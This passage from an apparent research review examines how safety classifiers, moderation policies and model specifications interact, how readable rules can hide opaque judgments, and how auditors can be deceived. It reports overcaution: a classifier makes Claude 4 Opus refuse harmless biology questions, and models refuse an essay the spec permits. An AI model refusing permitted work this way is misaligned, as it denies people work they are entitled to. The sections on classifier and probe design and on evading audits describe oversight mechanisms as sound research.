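In the other approach, the models saw the label definitions and ten past decisions for each label, but not the rest of the policy. The table shows results on the random posts, with the most typical posts for each label as examples.

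| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's moderation service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5, full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, past decisions | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, past decisions | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, past decisions | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

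The two approaches had similar F1 scores, but for Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 they produced different errors. When given past decisions as examples, both models caught many more of the unsafe posts but also raised more false alarms. The examples also took more computation because the models had to process their images each time, and Gemma 4 was about 6.5 times slower with them.

The choice of examples mattered too. When the researchers chose the past posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged too much, especially as rude. *Case as Judge* instead proposes counting each sufficiently close precedent as a vote and having moderators change the policy by relabelling precedents. A model then doesn't need to interpret a policy, but people who want to debate the policy would have to infer it from the precedents.

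The similar F1 scores don't show why trained classifiers can beat a written policy. The researchers used only ten examples per label, rather than tens of thousands, and took them from Bluesky's own decisions, about one in six of which they considered mistaken.

The scores on random posts also depend on very few cases. The recall figures are all consistent with a total of 24 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky's service found three and Gemini 3.5, using the policy, found 16. Gemini also flagged 13 safe posts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 15 million of the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected over ten months.

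### Unsafe posts that Bluesky missed

The third set provides much more evidence about missed harm. The researchers judged 34.6% of these posts unsafe, although Bluesky's service had labelled none of them. Gemini 3.5 found 87% of the unsafe ones, with a precision of 80%. The researchers had picked posts that closely resembled labelled ones, so the share of unsafe posts across Bluesky is much lower (2.7% in the random set).

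The researchers judged these posts by Bluesky's existing categories, so most of them break rules that Bluesky already has. The failure was in enforcement, not in the policy, and a new rule would not fix it. A team that finds harmful posts its system has missed should first check whether the policy already covers them.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4, a learned safety classifier that Meta trained on its own list of harms. It had a precision of 0.09 and an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 to 0.24, but Llama 4, the general model it was built from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. With its own list, Llama Guard 4 also flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, all of which the researchers considered safe. Anyone who looked for gaps in Bluesky's policy by collecting posts on which this classifier disagreed with the policy would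 mostly find false alarms.

*Policy Over Purpose* found that only systems that receive their policy in the prompt can be steered. A classifier with a fixed list of harms is probably more useful for finding gaps in the policy it was trained to enforce.

Even models that receive the policy don't necessarily use all of it. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labelled, the two models never cited 40% of the 177 rules. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts. The models cited similar rules when they reached the same verdict and rather different ones when they disagreed. In some disagreements about rudeness, Gemma 4 cited the definition and Qwen 3.5 cited an exception. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better, and agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a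 kappa of 0.27). The policy team would have to decide how the definition and the exception fit together.

### Stress-testing a published specification

Unlike Bluesky's policy, which governs what people post, a model specification describes how a chatbot should behave, and developers use it in training. In the study introduced earlier, Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in these specifications by collecting questions on which models behave differently.

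The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs, such as social equity and business effectiveness, and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In other versions of each request, the user already favoured one side. This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each one. Claude 4 Opus scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each value. The measure of disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations:

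*D* = max( SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2 )

The researchers set the threshold for high disagreement at a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result when six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged strongly in more than 70,000.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification public at the time. They report 5 to 13 times more violations in scenarios where models disagreed. A scenario counted as a violation only if all five models failed the check, and a verdict of "ambiguous" counted as a failure. The lower figure compares scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with a random sample of all scenarios (5.1% against 1.1%). The higher figure is the thirteenfold difference described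 earlier, between the scenarios with the most and least disagreement.

Only joint failures count, because five very different answers to one question cover many of the possible responses. If the judges reject all five, the question may have no acceptable answer.

One contradiction in the Model Spec involves risky requests that could have a legitimate purpose, such as research. The Spec tells the model to "assume best intentions" but also restricts dangerous information, so the model may break one of these rules whether it helps or refuses. To fix this, OpenAI would have to state which rule takes priority or list the kinds of information it means to restrict.

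The Model Spec calls for an objective point of view, which proved ambiguous when a user asked whether an internet company should charge poorer communities less. One OpenAI model emphasised fairness, another emphasised the market, and the judges faulted both. People could reasonably disagree about what an objective answer would be, so the Model Spec needs an example or a clearer standard.

Disagreement between models does not reveal every fault. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the Model Spec also says that no topic is off limits and tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. A search limited to disagreements would have missed it. In other scenarios, the models' answers differed widely and the judges accepted them all. When a user in a dangerous area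 asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused, while others also suggested safer ways to stay protected. The specification gave the judges no basis for preferring the more helpful refusals.

In a summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues note that differences in training data and methods also affect how models behave, so disagreement does not always come from the text. Training can also fail to make a model follow a clear rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) checked 16 models from six developers against their developers' own guidelines, using each developer's own model as the judge, and found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. In such cases, the remedy may be to retrain the model rather than revise the text.

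One comparison in the stress test does involve a safety classifier. Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet did, mainly because Anthropic had added a classifier to Opus that screens for biological weapons. Many of the questions that only Opus refused were harmless, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. These questions are a small set of disagreements from a real system, but the examples that Zhang and colleagues describe are false alarms, and written rules should not reproduce them.

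### From a constitution to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic builds this kind of classifier from a written text, which is the reverse of extracting rules from a classifier.

1. People write a constitution that lists allowed and forbidden classes of content. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. Claude generates many prompts and replies for every class.
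3. A program varies them, for instance by translating them into other languages.
4. Anthropic trains classifiers on the results, along with harmless questions from a contractor that help to reduce false alarms.

Anthropic says it can adapt the constitution quickly when new threats appear. But it then has to generate new examples and retrain the classifiers before the change takes effect, which a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard does not have to do. The constitution is also an incomplete guide to what the classifiers block, as the refused study plan shows.

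The 2026 version is harder to describe in words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The probe multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. It screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, which reads the text. The system then combines the two scores:

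final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose positive scores mean harmful and the system flags anything above zero. If the classifier gives a conversation −1 and the probe gives it +2, the final score is 0.65, so the system flags it even though the classifier scored the text as safe.

The constitution describes kinds of content and doesn't mention internal activity, but the probe learned from the same examples as the text classifiers, with labels from another classifier trained on the constitution. Even so, its scores differed more from a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores differed from each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier caught more harmful conversations than either did alone. Anthropic concludes that each appears to detect things the other can't.

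This doesn't prove that the probe detects harms the constitution omits. It may detect the same forbidden content by different signs, and two detectors that make different mistakes usually work better together even if neither detects a new kind of harm. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did, so some of its additional flags are false positives.

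The conversations that the probe flags and the text classifier passes would be a good place to look for missing rules. People could check whether each one falls under a forbidden class in the constitution. Cunningham and colleagues use the disagreements between the two classifiers to improve detection and do not report trying to write any of them down. They also aim to keep false alarms rare. In a month-long trial on real traffic, which did not affect users, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations that the probe sent for a second check.

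### Who gets the credit for a rule change

No public change log for a constitution, model specification or usage policy appears to credit a new rule to a classifier's finding. The closest records come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says most updates to the Model Spec come from four sources: public feedback, problems that staff notice during development and testing, changes in other policies, and new products or abilities. A classifier's finding could fall under the second, but OpenAI doesn't mention any such finding. OpenAI says it may change either the model or the text when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec.

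OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The updates cover subjects such as agents, mental health, teenage users and false premises. The notes attribute some changes to public input or new products, but none to a classifier.

The closest thing to an example is the mental health update of October 2025, which extended the section on self-harm to include signs of delusion and mania. Earlier that month, OpenAI said it was already detecting conversations that showed acute distress and sending them to models better able to respond. Those detections could have informed the new text, but the notes don't connect the two.

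In another case, an automated finding led to a documented change in the model rather than in the written rules. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini after less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. This was the right response if the existing rules were sound and the new version broke them more often.

Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. This document guides Claude's own behaviour and is separate from the constitution used to train the classifiers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one of the main reasons for the change was that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the new text explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Anthropic therefore addressed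 gaps in the old text by adding explanation, which a model can apply to cases that nobody listed.

Anthropic also revised its usage policy in October 2026. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports a new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude, with exemptions for ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. The update also tightened rules on surveillance, weapons software and election targeting. Goa does not mention any classifier findings that led to these changes.

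The lack of public examples is only weak evidence that companies never use classifiers in this way. Release notes are short and seldom describe the evidence behind a change, and a company might not want to reveal a gap that people could have exploited. Some findings may reach a policy indirectly, through people. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs deliberation, appeals and an understanding of a community's values. If a classifier wrongly removed a post and its author appealed, the resulting rule change would probably be recorded as user feedback.

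OpenAI describes a continuous loop for training one of its learned classifiers, the moderation model it offers to developers. The loop combines real-world data with active learning, in which a program selects the cases the classifier is likely to learn most from. Experts label these cases, and the labels become new training data. The experts are well placed to notice harms that the policy doesn't mention, so a team could ask them to record such cases separately for the people who write the rules.

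## Case reports and user studies of people working with extracted rules

A readable rule helps only if its readers can judge it, correct it or learn from it. Few studies have tested whether they can. The best evidence comes from studies of medicine, apartment prices and chess, along with one small study of safety rules for agents.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results of a mid-1990s research project in the United States that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home.

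The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, versus 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset, the network was ahead by only about 0.02. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers also trained a rule-learning program. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a model had used this pattern to decide who could stay at home, these patients would have missed that care.

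The records did not contain the data needed to correct the mistake. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the second dataset, which covered 14,199 inpatients at 78 hospitals. Because it included only inpatients, it did not show what happens to someone with asthma and pneumonia who stays at home.

The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They still decided not to use the network, because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also get extra care, and the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but its weight for asthma was visible and easy to change, so they chose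 it instead.

On the second dataset, this choice reduced accuracy only slightly. Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods, including the rule learner and a neural network, by their error rate, the share of predicted survivors who died. When the models predicted that between 10% and 60% of patients would survive, their error rates were all within 1% of one another. On the first dataset, giving up the network reduced accuracy much more.

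The asthma rule came from the patients' records rather than from the network. Caruana and colleagues assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. This is likely, but they don't report testing it. Adding asthma to some patients' records and rerunning the network would test it directly, but this method would work only for patterns that someone already suspected.

The rule learner had also missed some patterns. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the data contained similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the researchers noticed only when they trained a newer kind of readable model. That model adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

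risk score = *b* + Σ_*j* *f*_*j*(*x*_*j*) + Σ_*j,k* *f*_*jk*(*x*_*j*, *x*_*k*)

Here *b* is a fixed offset. Each *f*_*j* is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, changes the risk, and each *f*_*jk* does the same for a pair of features. A doctor can look at a curve and redraw it if it is wrong. On the second dataset, the model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843.

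The heart rate curve exposed a different problem. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The database used zero for any rate that was normal or missing, which applied to 91% of patients.

Readable rules can therefore expose errors in the data as well as gaps in a policy. Safety data can contain the same kind of error as the hospital records. Suppose a company's staff review every payment above $10,000 that an agent proposes, and the company trains a classifier on which completed payments were fraudulent. Few of the large payments will be fraudulent, because staff stopped the suspicious ones. The classifier may then learn that large payments are safer, and a rule extracted from it would show this pattern. If the company dropped the reviews because of that rule, fraud would rise.

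Whether such a rule is wrong depends on what people use it for. Caruana (2022) points out that the pneumonia model works well for health insurers, who need to predict patients' outcomes under ordinary care. It needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The payment rule would likewise be fine for estimating next year's fraud losses if the reviews continued.

### Practitioners' ratings of AutoSpec

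The pneumonia researchers spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted their medical knowledge. AutoSpec repairs the rules of formal monitors, and its developers asked whether practitioners find its rules easy to understand and change.

Ma and colleagues recruited ten people with more than a year's experience of building or running machine-learning systems. Each considered four scenarios, two about agents running code and two about household robots. For each scenario, they saw the agent's trace, the correct label, one explanation of the verdict from AutoSpec's rules and one from a language-model classifier. They rated both methods from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

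| Question | AutoSpec's rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: how easy is it to see why the method reached its verdict? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Actionability: how easy is it to modify the method to improve it? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust: how confident would you be about using it in production? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Ten people each answered three questions about each of four scenarios, giving 120 comparisons. They rated AutoSpec higher in 101 comparisons and gave equal ratings in the other 19. The comparisons are not independent, because each person supplied twelve.

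The largest gap was in actionability. Participants suggested precise edits to the rules but worried that changing the classifier's prompt might accidentally unblock other dangerous actions. This worry is reasonable regardless of the ratings, because adding a condition to one rule can only affect the cases that rule flags, while a new sentence in a prompt could change any verdict.

The study measured the opinions of participants who already knew the right answer. It did not measure whether they could predict a rule's verdict on a new trace or notice a wrong verdict. Ma and colleagues also do not report testing the suggested edits. Participants could give a near-perfect score for interpretability and still overlook a serious fault, such as the repaired network rule's failure to catch a theft spread over two actions.

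A better test would hide the label, ask participants what the rule will do, and then ask whether the rule should do that. A much larger set of experiments did something similar with a model that predicts apartment prices.

### Whether seeing the formula helps people catch mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which kept them from choosing hypotheses to fit the results.

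Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or all eight that participants could see. The two versions agreed on the price of nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

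In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, *g* the participant's guess at it and *u* the participant's own estimate, the two main measures are:

simulation error = |*m* − *g*|

deviation = |*m* − *u*|

A low simulation error means the participant understands what the model will do. A low deviation means the participant follows the model, which is sensible for ordinary apartments but not when the model is badly wrong.

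People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

The researchers then tested people on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overvalued because it added a fixed price per bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the price per bathroom.

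| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

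Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the strange layout. The last two experiments fit this explanation. People who had already estimated a price had looked at the apartment first, and the warning pointed the problem out directly. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula may also have been influenced by their own accurate guesses of the inflated prediction. The effect remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, so those guesses cannot be the whole explanation.

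Confidence ratings were a poor guide to behaviour in these experiments. In the first, people who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula, but they did not follow the model more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment. We therefore cannot infer from AutoSpec's high trust scores how practitioners would act on its verdicts.

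The experiments are limited evidence about safety rules. The participants were not specialists, the task was to estimate a number, and all four experiments used the same kind of model. A safety rule with two or three yes-or-no conditions may also be easier to understand than a pricing formula. Still, a content reviewer could miss a similar mistake. A reviewer who sees GAVEL's phishing rule next to a request for help with a CV may confirm that the request meets the rule's conditions without asking whether it is harmful.

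The experiments suggest having reviewers judge each case before they see the rule or its verdict, and having software warn them when a case is unlike those used to develop the rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed similar precautions but did not test them in real work.

Seeing the formula did help one group, the researchers themselves. They designed the three-bathroom apartment by searching the formula for a case where it would fail, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. A policy team can test a draft rule the same way before adopting it, by asking which innocent cases meet all its conditions and which harmful ones do not. The experiments give no reason to think that readability hinders this kind of testing, which is a different task from reviewing a queue of cases.

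### Teaching grandmasters by example

People can also learn from a model without a written rule. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

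They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations of a game. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it chose and some worse ones it had considered, and recorded the network's internal activity at every step. They then looked for a direction *v* in that activity that separated the two:

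minimise Σ_*i* |*v*_*i*| such that *v* · *z*⁺_*t* ≥ *v* · *z*⁻_*t* at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ is the activity along the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ is the activity along a worse one. Minimising the sum makes most entries of *v* zero, which removes irrelevant information. The inequality is reversed for ideas that a good plan avoids. Each direction is a candidate concept, and its examples are other positions where the same inequalities hold.

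Most candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters.

1. **Can another program learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **Is it new to people?** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

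At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive.

Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts in three phases. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
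| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was small. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers checked for this kind of general learning in programs by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

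The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept, and Schut and colleagues say their method does not produce one. The researchers' own descriptions were vague. They summarise one concept as roughly moving pieces across the whole board, and admit that it may not be clear what two puzzles for another concept have in common. The study is evidence that people can learn something from a network's internal activity, but it does not show that anyone can write it down as a rule.

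Some of what a network uses may not match any concept people already have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, in a different network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

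A safety team could teach reviewers in the same way, by showing them groups of cases that a classifier flagged and similar ones it passed. But reviewers who learned to reproduce the classifier's verdicts would also learn its mistakes. This risk hardly arises in chess, where AlphaZero's wins gave the grandmasters good reason to learn from its moves. A safety classifier's verdicts have no such independent test, so reviewers would have to judge the cases for themselves first, as they do when they sort a disagreement set.

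Reviewers who had only learned to recognise the cases would have no written rule for others to debate or amend, even if their verdicts were right. The team could ask them to write down what they had learned and give that text to people who had never seen the examples. If those people judged new cases about as well as the reviewers did, the text would have captured most of what the examples taught.

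## How a readable rule can hide an opaque judgment

Laundering means presenting an opaque judgment as a reasoned rule, so that it gains authority it has not earned. It can happen without any dishonesty, and it takes three forms:

- **A stand-in rule** doesn't produce the verdict it is supposed to explain. For example, a classifier removes a post partly because of the writer's dialect, and the notice cites a clause on harassment that someone matched to the post afterwards.
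- **A copied rule** does produce the verdicts, but it came from a judgment that nobody examined. Suppose a team extracts the rule "flag messages that mention a money transfer and a foreign phone number" from a classifier. The team enforces it exactly, without checking how many of those messages come from families sending money home.
- **A vague rule** leaves the real decision to an opaque executor. If a policy bans messages that "exploit vulnerable people", a language model has to decide who is vulnerable, and nobody can read its criteria.

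### Searching for a rule that looks fair

Researchers have studied rules that stand in for an opaque model mostly in decisions about loans, income and crime. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company whose opaque model treats one group worse than another. When people from that group complain, the company keeps the model but looks for a readable list of rules that gives mostly the same verdicts and appears fairer. It then presents the list as the explanation for the model's decisions.

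Their program, LaundryML, measures unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable verdicts. It searches for the rule list that minimises

(1 − *β*) × disagreement + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × length

Disagreement is one minus fidelity, and *β* and *λ* are the weights on unfairness and length. After finding the best list, the program bans one of that list's conditions and searches again, repeating this until it has 50 lists. From the lists with at most half the model's unfairness, the researchers picked the one with the highest fidelity.

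They tried this on two models, one that predicted income from US census data and one that predicted reoffending from Florida criminal records.

| Data | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An automated audit also rated the lists as fair. Sex was the second most important feature in the income model and the least important in the rule list.

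High fidelity to a classifier does little to prevent a rule from hiding a gap in how often the classifier flags different groups, because changing a few verdicts can close much of that gap. Suppose a safety classifier flags 200 of 1,000 posts in dialect A and 70 of 1,000 in dialect B, a gap of 13 percentage points. A rule that flags 35 fewer posts in A and 35 more in B, but otherwise matches the classifier, has a gap of only 6 points and still agrees with the classifier on 96.5% of posts.

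The reoffending list was less convincing because it gave the wrong verdict for a quarter of the people. A company could avoid this problem by writing a separate explanation for each person. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women whom the income model had classed as low earners. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave the same verdict as the model and showed no unfairness among similar people. The women could expose the trick by comparing their explanations, but only if they knew about one another.

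In these experiments, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group that complained. Even so, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations can also apply to later decisions about other people and can transfer from one opaque model to another.

### Whether misleading explanations win trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people believe explanations of this kind. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often chose previous jail terms and missed court dates.

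The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
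| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The jump from about 10% to 70% or more is much harder to explain by chance, and it happened even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations.

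Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity. Suppose everyone who writes in dialect A posts in one particular forum, and nobody else does. A classifier that reacts to the dialect and a rule that flags the forum would agree on every post in the data. They would differ only on cases missing from the data, such as a post in dialect A in another forum.

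The remaining six students could explore several explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of these students trusted the model. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that readers should be able to choose what an explanation covers.

### Detecting a stand-in rule

In the dialect example, the rule fails to flag 35 posts in dialect A that the classifier flags, and it flags 35 in dialect B that the classifier passes. An approximation made in good faith would probably make similar mistakes in both dialects. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces FRAUD-Detect, a test based on such differences between groups. For each group, the test calculates how often the rule reproduces the model's positive and negative verdicts. It raises an alarm if the distance between the two groups' rates exceeds a threshold.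 In one experiment, halving a decision tree's apparent unfairness quadrupled this distance.

A company that knows about the test can search for rules that stay below the threshold. For one model of the Florida records, which had an unfairness of 0.214, the company could still present a rule with zero unfairness when the threshold was 0.2. When the threshold was 0.1, the fairest rule it could present had an unfairness of 0.107.

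The threshold can't be zero, because honest rules also hide some unfairness. If a rule reproduces a share *T* of the classifier's flags and wrongly flags a share *F* of the cases it passes, and both shares are the same in every group, then

gap of the rule = gap of the classifier × (*T* − *F*)

With *T* at 90% and *F* at 2%, a 13-point gap shrinks to 11.4 points even without manipulation. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* found that honest explanations can also be more faithful for some groups than for others. The auditor must also know which groups to compare.

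FRAUD-Detect works only if the auditor sees real verdicts. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) proposes statistical tests of whether the sample a company submits matches its original data. To detect companies that alter their model's answers during an audit, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes including queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If a company alters 5% of its answers at random, 60 such queries give about a 95% chance of catching it.

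A company can also change its model after passing. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. Suppose *N* decisions would widen the gap between two groups if the company reversed them, each group has *s* people, and the auditor checks *B* decisions. The company can then widen the gap by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

If the model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 400 of 1,000 in the other, *N* is 800. Even if an auditor chooses the best 300 decisions to check, the company can switch to a model that gives the same answers on those 300 but widens the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 70. This assumes the company can build any model it likes. In experiments with ordinary models, the changes were smaller.

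### Rudin's case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that companies should make high-stakes decisions with readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about the model 10% of the time, and an explanation that always agreed would make the original model unnecessary.

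An inaccurate explanation can also lead people to fault a model wrongly. Many US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score, to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. An approximation can use different facts from the model it imitates, so ProPublica's model doesn't show how COMPAS calculates its score.

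The usual defence of opaque models is that they are more accurate. Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

On data from one Florida county, a readable model and an opaque one were about equally accurate. Rudin therefore proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are.

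The argument is strongest for data that come as meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences. Chat messages don't come in that form, and OpenAI says trained classifiers can still outperform a model that reads the policy. A company could therefore comply with the ban and keep its safety classifier. Under the weaker proposal, the public would at least learn how much accuracy it gains from using an opaque classifier.

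A readable model prevents stand-in rules, because the published rule is the one that produces the verdicts, but it doesn't prevent copied rules. The Florida rule list was learned from arrest data, and arrests depend on whom the police stop as well as on who commits crimes. Anyone can read the list, but they can't tell from it whether anybody considered that difference. The rule that treated asthma as a good sign in pneumonia patients also came from a readable model.

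A company can also choose a rule because it gives the verdict the company wants. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on each of four datasets, covering credit, income and reoffending. They kept the models whose error was within 1% of the error of a model chosen in good faith. For 4.6% to 48.5% of people, depending on the dataset, at least one of these models reversed the decision. Requiring the models to pass several other performance checks reduced the share to between 3.4% and 35.0%.

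An auditor given the chosen model's code and data would find nothing wrong, because rerunning the code would produce the same model. Although these models were not short written rules, rule writers have similar freedom to choose. Findeis and colleagues warned that very different constitutions can fit the same preferences equally well.

Vague rules are harder to assess by Rudin's standard. A strict reading of that standard would rule out using a language model to execute the rule. A program would instead apply the rule to predicates such as "this message is a threat", but someone or something must still decide whether each predicate is true. If another classifier decides, the opaque judgment has only moved from the rule to the predicate.

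### Whether a public rule's origin matters

One reply is that people can contest a public rule wherever it came from. They judge laws by their content and effects, no matter who drafted them, and could judge extracted rules the same way. Rudin similarly argues that bias is easier to "detect and debate" in a readable model. Doctors could see that the asthma rule was dangerous without knowing how the program had found it.

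This is a good reply to anyone who would reject every extracted rule. A rule copied from a classifier may be very good. But readers can object to it only if they know something that conflicts with it. Doctors had that knowledge about asthma, whereas few users know how many messages about foreign money transfers are scams.

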